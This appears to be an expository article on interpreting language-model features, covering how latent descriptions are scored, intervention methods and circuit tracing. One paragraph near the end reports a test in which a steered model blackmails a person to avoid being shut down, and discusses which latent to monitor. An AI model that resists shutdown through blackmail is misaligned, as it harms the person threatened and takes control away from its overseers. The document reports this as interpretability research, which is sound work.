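A latent can score higher than the alternatives and still have a poor description. These are the first five latents in the dictionary for layer 1, in arbitrary order, with GPT-4's descriptions slightly shortened. A score of 1 means perfect prediction.

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
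| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The description with the highest score covers two unrelated things. The score measures how well a description predicts a unit's activity, not whether the unit has a single meaning, so a polysemantic unit can score highly if its description lists everything it responds to.

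### How a language model writes and scores a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the scoring method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted it to SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their version has four steps.

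1. Collect. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. Describe. They show another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their values listed. It writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common.
3. Predict. They give a language model the description and some new excerpts, without the latent's values, and ask it where the latent is active.
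4. Score. They compare its predictions with the latent's real activity.

For example, one latent was active on "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The resulting description covered prepositions and verbs for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. The team estimated that writing a million such descriptions would cost about $200.

The third step has several forms, which measure different things. Bills and colleagues used *simulation*, and Paulo and colleagues introduced *detection* and *fuzzing*.

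| Score | Question for the scoring model | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active is the latent on each token? | Rare text that fits the description but doesn't activate the latent |
| Detection | Is the latent active anywhere in this excerpt? | The right excerpt for the wrong token |
| Fuzzing | Are the marked tokens the ones that activate the latent? | The right word in the wrong context |

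The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real values. The fuzzing and detection scores count right and wrong answers, and they cost less than a fifth as much with the same scoring model. If a latent is active on "return" only in reports about investments, the description "the word 'return'" could do well on fuzzing but would do worse on detection, because the word also appears in excerpts where the latent is inactive. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason. They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so all three are useful but rough substitutes for human ratings.

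In the first results for neurons, the vast majority of descriptions scored badly, and GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did, according to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Bricken and colleagues used a version of simulation with Claude, testing each unit on 540 tokens and drawing half of the examples from across the unit's whole range of activation. Claude predicted the activity of latents significantly better than that of neurons, which agrees with Jermyn's ratings.

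These averages leave out some latents. In one large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of latents were active 200 times or fewer in the 10 million tokens, and half of those were never active. Paulo and colleagues expect 32-token excerpts to be too short for latents that depend on a longer stretch of text.

### Top examples and the illusion of a single meaning

The quickest way to guess what a unit represents is to read the texts on which it is most active. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can be badly misleading. They ran BERT, an older language model from Google, on several collections of sentences and looked at neuron 221 in its final layer. Its top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described people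 taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one collection would have found a clear answer, but a different one depending on the collection.

The team then tested how common this was. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Most troubling, the top sentences for directions chosen at random shared a pattern 82% of the time.

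Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along *any* direction tend to be close to one another and to have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences at the far end differ between collections.

This result means that ten coherent top examples are weak evidence for a feature, since an arbitrary direction can produce them too. SAE latents may still be better than random directions, because the paper's "neurons" are entries of BERT's final hidden state, the counterpart of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

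SAE latents have a milder version of the problem. Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions of more than 500 latents on examples from each tenth of the activation range. Descriptions based only on the top examples were good at excluding text on which the latent was inactive, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on weaker examples as well did better, which a test on top examples alone would not have shown, but some of them were too broad to be informative.

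### High scores for wrong descriptions

A description can score highly and still often be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of neurons reached. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted it, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and checked whether those words fitted the description.

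On average, 64% of the words that fitted the description activated the neuron, and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the description. One neuron with the description "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a music class on Wednesdays, inactive in a sentence about shopping on Thursdays, and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Descriptions paired with neurons at random did far worse, so GPT-4's descriptions captured something real about the neurons. But among these 300 neurons, a higher simulation score didn't mean a more accurate description (the correlation was −0.1).

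Huang and colleagues explain how a partly wrong description can get a perfect score. The simulation score used ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the error only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five will.

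Using equal numbers of active and inactive examples doesn't solve the problem. Paulo and colleagues score each latent on 100 excerpts of each kind, although they note that a latent is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose that a latent is active on one token in 10,000. Its description fits 90% of the tokens on which it is active (the hit rate) and 10% of the tokens on which it is inactive (the false-alarm rate). On a balanced test the description is right 90% of the time. In 10 million tokens of ordinary text, the counts are:

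| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 900 | 999,900 |
| Description doesn't fit | 100 | 8,999,100 |

The description picks out 1,000,800 tokens, and the latent is active on 900 of them, or 0.09%. Even if the false-alarm rate were only 1%, the latent would be inactive on more than 99% of the tokens picked out, yet the description would have about a one in three chance of making no mistakes on 100 inactive examples. For the latent to be active on half the tokens picked out, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000, which is too low to measure with 100 inactive examples.

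A high balanced score therefore shows that a description separates active text from typical inactive text. The description may still be far too broad, as "proper names" would be for a latent that is active only on Polish surnames. To check, a researcher has to look at text that fits the description and count how often the latent is active.

### Whether a latent is active on all the text that fits

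This count is the sensitivity that Bricken and colleagues examined for Arabic script. For most latents, no formula can recognise the right text, and if researchers use a written description instead, a low result could be due to either the latent or the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid descriptions. They give GPT-4.1-mini fifteen excerpts on which a latent is active and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. For a latent that is active on mentions of watermelons, these would be sentences about watermelons. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it is active.

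They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether flaws in the new texts caused these failures, human annotators compared the texts with the original excerpts without knowing where each came from. The annotators rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating excerpts.

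The true proportion could be quite different from the low figure of about 6% of well-described latents, because Tian and colleagues tested only latents that were fairly common and that stayed active when the excerpt was cut short. These conditions excluded 79% of latents in the widest dictionaries. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a narrower latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs, much as another latent covers "al-" in Arabic. The dictionary then represents the concept with more than one latent, so a researcher who monitors only the general one will miss part of what it seems to cover.

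In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases to measure sensitivity in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They separately varied the width and the number of latents allowed to be active, $k$. As $k$ rose from 32 to 128, reconstruction became more accurate, but sensitivity for the less common latents fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Width made almost no difference to sensitivity. The drop comes from TopK's ranking, because with a large $k$ many latents have activations close to the cut-off, and a slight change in wording can push one below it. In one case, a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning moved a latent from 128th place, the last that counted, to 155th.

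This result conflicts with Tian and colleagues' finding that SAEs with more active latents had higher average sensitivity at a given width. The measurements differ enough that both could be right. Tian and colleagues test single tokens and average over all latents that pass their filters. The 2026 study averages a text's activations into one vector, and its "rare" latents are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which is 50 to 500 times as often as in the base-rate example. A paraphrase can also remove the word a latent tracks, so some of the drops may be correct behaviour.

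Other researchers have tried to improve the descriptions themselves. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free English, which can be vague and inconsistent, with a small structured language for describing patterns in text. The resulting descriptions are as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an AI agent to propose competing descriptions and write prompts that can tell them apart. This produced better descriptions than writing them in a single attempt. OpenAI had already found in 2023 that searching for counterexamples raised scores. Such a search seems the right approach to the base-rate problem, because a deliberately chosen counterexample can expose an error that random text would almost never reveal.

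### What a good description establishes

A description that passed all of these tests would support the most modest claim about a latent, that a person can say when it is active, but only within the range of activation that researchers have tested. For example, "Arabic script" is an excellent description of one latent at values above 5 but a poor one near zero.

A latent that activates on Arabic script may only reflect a property of the text, so showing that it is part of the model's computation requires other evidence. Automated scores are weak evidence of this, because dictionaries with frozen random directions can score nearly as well as trained ones.

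Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to use its descriptions, which it had written only from examples of activity, to guess which next tokens each unit made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The SAE's training did not use the latents' effects on the output, so this result is evidence about the model as well as the text. But the researchers had only approximated those effects from the weights. To see what a latent does when the model runs, they had to change its value.

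## Changing a feature and watching the model's behaviour

A unit can track a concept perfectly even if the network never uses that unit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a tiny network that outputs the same number $x$ it receives. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is 0 times unit 1, plus 2 times unit 2, plus 1 times unit 3. A probe could read the input from unit 1 without error, but changing unit 1 doesn't affect the output because its outgoing weight is zero. Only unit 3, which has the same value as unit 1 on every input, carries the input to the output.

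No record of when these units are active could distinguish unit 1 from unit 3. The same problem can arise in a language model when two properties of text tend to occur together. French text has many accented letters, so a latent for French and a latent for accented letters would be active on much of the same text, but perhaps only one of them affects the next word. To find out which, a researcher has to *intervene* by setting an internal value by hand, letting the model continue from there, and comparing the result with a normal run.

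### Ablation, steering and interchange

In the formulas below, $h$ is the activation, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $\hat w_i$ is its direction, as before, and $h'$ is the activation after the change.

*Ablation* sets the latent to zero, which removes its contribution:

$$h' = h - z_i\hat w_i$$

*Steering* adds a chosen multiple of the direction, whatever the latent's current value:

$$h' = h + \alpha\hat w_i$$

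*Interchange*, also called activation patching, gives the latent the value $z_i^{*}$ that it has when the model reads a different text:

$$h' = h + (z_i^{*} - z_i)\hat w_i$$

If the latent's value is 3 on the current text and 0.5 on the other, ablation subtracts 3 times the direction, steering with $\alpha = 10$ adds 10 times the direction, and interchange subtracts 2.5 times the direction. In a common variant of steering, researchers *clamp* the latent to a fixed value $c$, which adds $(c - z_i)\hat w_i$. For a direction that doesn't come from a dictionary, the dot product of the activation with the direction (scaled to length 1) replaces $z_i$.

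All of these formulas keep the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Dropping that part would itself worsen the model's predictions and obscure the effect of the latent.

Ablation tests whether the model depends on the latent for a particular text. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, and normally inactive components sometimes take over when researchers disable another. Steering tests whether raising the latent is enough to change behaviour, often on text where the latent would otherwise be inactive. Interchange lets researchers predict the effect more exactly, because they take the new value from a text whose content they know.

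### When a swap identifies a variable

*Causal abstraction* is a framework that uses such predictions to test whether a feature is a particular variable. The researcher writes a small program that the model might be carrying out, matches one of the program's variables to a feature, and makes the same swap in both. The feature counts as that variable if swapping its value changes the model's output in the same way as the program's and changes nothing else.

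A model should complete the sentence "After Ana and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with "Ana". A program could do this by using a variable to record whether the repeated name came first or second, then giving the name in the other position. Tom came second, so the program gives the first name. If a researcher replaces the variable's value with its value from "After Tom and Ana arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the repeated name came first, the program gives the second name in the original sentence, which is "Tom". A model that uses this variable should make the same mistake, whereas damage to a model could produce many different wrong words.

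The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the model's answer matches the program's. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a score of 100% would make the program a faithful explanation of the model, but only for the swaps the researchers tried. Scores that high are uncommon.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

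Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported the best-known steering experiments in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent that was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in English, in several other languages and in images. When the team clamped it to ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

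A latent for errors in code gave a more informative result, because the team could both increase and decrease its activation. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typing errors in English prose. When the team clamped the latent high on correct code, the model produced a false error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug. In one case the model rewrote the code correctly, though Templeton and colleagues warn that this depended on details of the prompt.

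These results support the team's interpretations because the team based them only on text where the latents were active, then tested them on text where the latents were inactive. If a description merely fitted a pattern in the text, there would be no particular reason to expect it to predict what the model would write. But the team chose its main examples because they were easy to interpret and says that they aren't representative, so the experiments don't show how often a description predicts a latent's effect.

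### Moving Paris to Japan

Making a model talk about a bridge tests only part of the causal-abstraction criterion, since it doesn't check that everything else stays the same. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RAVEL*, that checks this too. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. They tested Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, mainly on facts it already got right.

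Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain group of latents encodes a city's country.

1. The model reads "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher records the values of those latents at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. The model reads "Paris is in the country of", and the researcher inserts Tokyo's values at the last token of "Paris". If the latents encode the country, the answer should change from "France" to "Japan".
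3. The model reads "People in Paris speak", and the researcher makes the same swap. If the latents encode only the country, the answer should still be "French".

The *cause* score is the share of swaps in which the country changes as predicted. The *isolation* score is the share in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the mean of the two:

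$$\text{score} = \tfrac12(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

For example, suppose the country changes correctly in 80% of swaps, and the other five attributes stay the same in 30%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90% of them. Isolation is then 60%, and the final score is 70%.

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50% on this scale, because it would get 0% for cause and about 100% for isolation. Huang and colleagues' SAE scored 48.6% on entities held back for testing and 46.8% on held-back prompt wordings, so by this measure it did no better than leaving the model alone. The best method scored 60.1% and 65.6% on the same tests. It learns a set of directions by making many swaps during training, and its training rewards both changing the target attribute and preserving the others.

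The comparison favours methods that train on swaps, since the test consists of swaps. The SAE was also small by later standards, with 16,384 latents, and its reconstruction error lowered its score because the inserted activations were reconstructions. A better SAE might score higher, but that wouldn't settle whether its features are meaningful either, because dictionaries with frozen random directions do nearly as well as trained ones on tests including RAVEL.

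All five supervised methods also had trouble separating country from language, though language and continent could be separated. The methods may be poor, or the model may derive a city's language partly from its country. If so, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language, and the isolation score penalises a correct result. Researchers therefore need to specify which variables depend on which before "changes nothing else" has a definite meaning.

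### Values that no text produces

Clamping a latent to ten times its maximum gives the model an activation that it would never have when reading text, so the response may reveal little about what the latent does at ordinary values. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several steering methods and found that with every one, models followed instructions less well as the steering got stronger.

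Damage to the model alone can't easily explain why changing one latent makes the model talk about bridges and changing another makes it produce false error messages. These specific responses are good evidence that the latents' directions are connected to those concepts somewhere in the model. They are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on those directions, because a direction might affect the output only at values that never occur in normal operation.

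Interchange partly answers this objection because every value it inserts comes from a real text, but the combination of inserted and original values can still be new. No ordinary text describes a city that is in Japan but otherwise like Paris, and a swap along a single direction can produce an overall activation that never occurs when the model processes ordinary text.

### Dormant pathways

In the three-unit network, this can make a swap work through a route that the network doesn't use. The hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. Consider the direction halfway between units 1 and 2:

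$$v = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\ 0\right)$$

When the input is 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and when it is 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Copying the value along $v$ from the second case into the first adds 2 to each of units 1 and 2, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but never affects the output, while unit 2 can affect the output but is zero on every input. The swap uses the variation in unit 1 to make unit 2 nonzero, so the output makes $v$ look like the variable that holds the input when it isn't.

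Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2 small when it completes sentences with two names. They looked for the variable that records the repeated name's position, including in the neurons of an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. Their method trains a direction so that swapping along it changes the answer. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction would remove the preference on average, and a larger one would reverse it.

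| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the layer's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction within the layer removed nearly half of the preference, even though swapping the entire layer had no useful effect. The layer has plenty of room for such directions. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so changes along at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space don't affect what it writes.

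In their reply, Wu and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. They argue that directions that carry information often lie partly in a region that later weights ignore, and that this is a fact about the network's geometry. They also apply the third row's test to unit 3 of the small network, which everyone agrees is the real variable. After they remove the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject a correct answer.

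That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is less than 1, whereas the interchange formula assumes a direction of length 1. If we rescale the vector to length 1, the swap gives 5. It also gives 5 for the misleading direction $v$, so the test can't be used to distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units would exchange the directions' roles. The toy example illustrates the mechanism well, but it can't settle the dispute.

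Wu and colleagues regard a direction that changes 4.2% of GPT-2 small's answers as a failure to find anything, and report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on a different model and task. They add that a reduced preference for the right name can be misleading. If the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference roughly halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three directions of this strength would together change the answer.

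The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Both find the position variable in the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' direction changes 70% of answers, and neither thinks the model normally gets it from the MLP layer. The single direction in that layer stops looking like a variable when the whole layer is swapped, so researchers should compare the effect of swapping a direction with the effect of swapping its whole layer. SAE latents are probably less prone to this problem than directions trained to change the answer, because SAE training doesn't search for effects on the output.

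### Comparison with simpler methods

If a latent is the model's own variable for a concept, we might expect changing it to control that concept especially well. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. They took 500 concepts for each layer from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and measured both detection and steering.

For detection, they measured how well each method separated text containing the concept from text without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating reduces it heavily. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and any zero gives zero.

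| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
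| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAE latents did badly at both tasks. Subtracting average activations, which requires no dictionary, gave a better direction for steering. The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well can evidently be a poor one for producing it. Choosing a different latent for its detection score brought SAEs close to the best methods at detection but slightly lowered their steering score.

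The model may still use these latents despite the low scores. Prompting draws on everything the model has learned about following instructions, so it's a demanding standard for a change to one direction in one layer. Wu and colleagues also attribute the low scores partly to the latents' descriptions, which often concern particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If a description is wrong, steering with the latent will fail to produce the described concept, even if the latent has a definite effect of its own.

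Jørgensen and Hansen's later paper, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), supports this last point. They replaced the published descriptions of latents with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each latent to the tag that best fitted its activity, kept the 50 best pairs for each site, and chose a separate steering strength for each pair. On Gemma 2 9B, latents matched to tags from several of the sites came close to the published LoRA score but still did worse than prompting.

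The LoRA score isn't directly comparable, because it comes from the original concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that they were easier. But the gap between latents and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, and easier labels can't fully explain that. Jørgensen and Hansen also used a filter that favours latents with a direct effect on the output, but removing it made only a modest difference. So for the latents whose activity most closely matched a tag, most of the steering effect didn't depend on the filter. These were the best 50 matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones.

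### Latents that detect without driving

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported two latents that look alike but have different effects. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner asked a model for the color of grass. Two latents from a cross-layer transcoder were active on the same token of the question. Both were most active on text about green and directly promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other left it unchanged.

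Latents A and B differ in which later latents they connect to. The researchers ranked these connections by weight, adjusted for how often the two connected latents are active together, so that the top-ranked connections reflect what happens on ordinary text. Latent A connects mainly to latents for the numerical codes that web pages use for colors. Latent B connects to latents for naming colors, including one that makes the model output the word "green". Latent A should therefore matter when the model is asked for a color code. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed latent A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

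They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to be that one. They scored the rankings on a scale where 0 means that the right latent always came first and random guessing would average 0.5.

| What Opus 4.7 saw about each latent | Average rank of the right latent |
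|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| That text and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus 4.7 did little better than chance when given only the activating text. Connections helped, but the best result was still far from 0. The researchers chose groups in which the latents were hard to tell apart, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

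The same contrast appeared in a test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do so. Of several latents related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on desperation, while the others connected to latents for discussing it. Steering with that one made the model blackmail the person, but steering with the others didn't. Any of these latents might be reasonable to watch when monitoring the model for desperation, but preventing the blackmail would require knowing which one drives it.

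A latent can drive the output on some prompts and only detect a concept on others. Ablating latent A would not have changed the answer to the question about grass, so a researcher who tested only that question would have concluded that the model doesn't use it. An ablation with no effect rules out a role only in the answers tested, and researchers can use the latent's connections to later latents to decide where else to look.

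## Tracing how features are computed from one another

If suppressing a latent changes the model's answer, the latent affects the output, but the experiment doesn't show the steps in between. In a program, one instruction computes a variable's value and later instructions read it. If latents are variables in this sense, researchers should be able to find the earlier latents that set a given latent's value and the later ones that use it. They should also be able to predict how changing one latent affects the others. Researchers call a set of units connected in this way a *circuit*.

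Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced circuits of this kind in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs at many places in a model and estimated how much each latent contributed to a particular choice, such as "is" over "are". They included the reconstruction error as a separate unit, so that the circuits still covered whatever the SAEs missed. In one application, a classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A person examined the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier then relied much more on profession, so the descriptions of the latents were good enough to guide the correction. But SAE latents lack the constant connections that transcoders provide, and most later work on circuits has used transcoders.

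### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one next token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for a small 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

1. Replace. They put a cross-layer transcoder in place of the model's MLP layers. The largest had 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.
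2. Freeze. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each token position draws on each earlier one. They hold these fixed, along with the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it.
3. Correct. At each layer and token, they add an *error term*, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.
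4. Connect. They compute the direct effect of every active latent, token and error term on every later latent and on the scores of the likeliest next tokens.
5. Prune. They keep the parts of the graph with the most influence on the output.
6. Test. They change the values of latents in the original model and compare the effects with what the graph predicts.

Freezing makes step 4 simple. Once attention and rescaling are constants, nothing nonlinear stands between one latent and the next, so the reading of latent $t$ is a plain sum over its sources:

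$$r_t = \sum_s z_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $z_s$ is the value of source $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is a constant for that prompt. Suppose a latent for Texas has a reading of 6.0, of which 4.5 comes from latents for Dallas, 0.9 from latents for the word "state" and 0.6 from error terms. Without the Dallas latents, the reading would be 1.5, and the Texas latent would switch off if its threshold were 2.

About a hundred latents are active at each token, so even a short prompt can have millions of connections. To prune them, the team scales the inputs of each unit so that their sizes add up to 1 and multiplies these shares along each path. If Dallas supplies 75% of the input to Texas, Texas supplies 60% of the input to a latent that promotes the word "Austin", and that latent supplies 50% of the input to the output, the path carries 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 22.5%. A direct connection from Dallas to the output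 worth 5% would raise the total influence of Dallas to 27.5%. With the shares in a table $A$, the influence over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

At the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the units and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The shares don't depend on sign, so inputs of +5 and −5 both count as important even though they cancel out.

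Hundreds of units can still remain. The researchers grouped latents with similar roles by hand because no automatic method they tried gave the groupings they needed. For example, three latents respond to "digital" in different contexts, but in a prompt about an acronym, only the word's first letter, D, matters.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku. In the paper's introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, as a person would, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

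In the graph, latents for Dallas activate a group of latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes names of capitals. Both groups activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" that skips the Texas step.

The team then suppressed each group in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas latents became less active, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

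For the most telling test, the researchers first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the corresponding group of features for California. When they then suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". For places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new group more strongly before the answer changed.

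Neither prompt contains the word "Sacramento". Damage to the model, or a general push towards California, would not by itself pick out the capital, so a later part of the model must have used the inserted value to look up a capital. This is the interchange test from causal abstraction, with the US state as the variable.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues point out that two directly connected latents are almost certain to pass an intervention test, because the researchers have already computed the direct effect from the weights, and with attention frozen the result can differ little from it. The drop in the Texas latents when the team suppressed the Dallas latents is therefore poor evidence, though the change in the model's answer is good evidence. The interventions were also strong. The team usually set latents to negative values, which they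 never take on ordinary text, because setting them to zero often changed too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their groups of latents capture only part of each mechanism.

In the same paper's poem example, the model stores a value at one token and reads it at another. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers suppressed both and activated a latent for "green", one token at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did so at the line break. They found such latents in about half of the poems they tried. For the rest, they can't tell whether the model doesn't plan or the transcoder lacks the latents.

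### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues could check addition more closely because there are only 10,000 problems with two numbers below 100, few enough to plot each latent's value on all of them. For 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size. On the last-digit route, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for that pair, which activates latents for sums ending in 5. On another route, the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to a latent for sums near 92, and the routes together give 95.

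When the team suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit route weakened, the size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The team warns against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 in 98 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the latents for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that would match 6 + 6.

The latent for the pair looks redundant, but a short argument shows why some such step is needed. A latent that reads the two numbers directly has a reading of the form $f(a)+g(b)$. It follows that

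$$r(1,4)+r(2,3) = r(1,3)+r(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. A latent for "the sum is 5" would need positive readings for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But then at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would have a positive reading too, and neither sum is 5. (The argument takes the threshold as zero.) The model, whose neurons also apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, faces the same constraint.

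When the researchers labelled these latents from ordinary text, they mistakenly concluded that a latent representing the pair 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5. Latents for the pair and for the sums are active in similar places, but one is an input to the other. The researchers found the mistake by looking at the full plots, but most concepts can't be plotted this way.

### How closely the graphs follow the model

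On the prompt it was built for, the corrected replacement model always gives exactly the same output as the original model, because the error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way. To test that, researchers can remove the error terms, measure how much of the computation passes through them, or perturb both models and compare the results.

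| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Same top next token, replacement running without corrections (18-layer model) | 50% |
| Error in rebuilding MLP outputs (18-layer model) | 11.5% |
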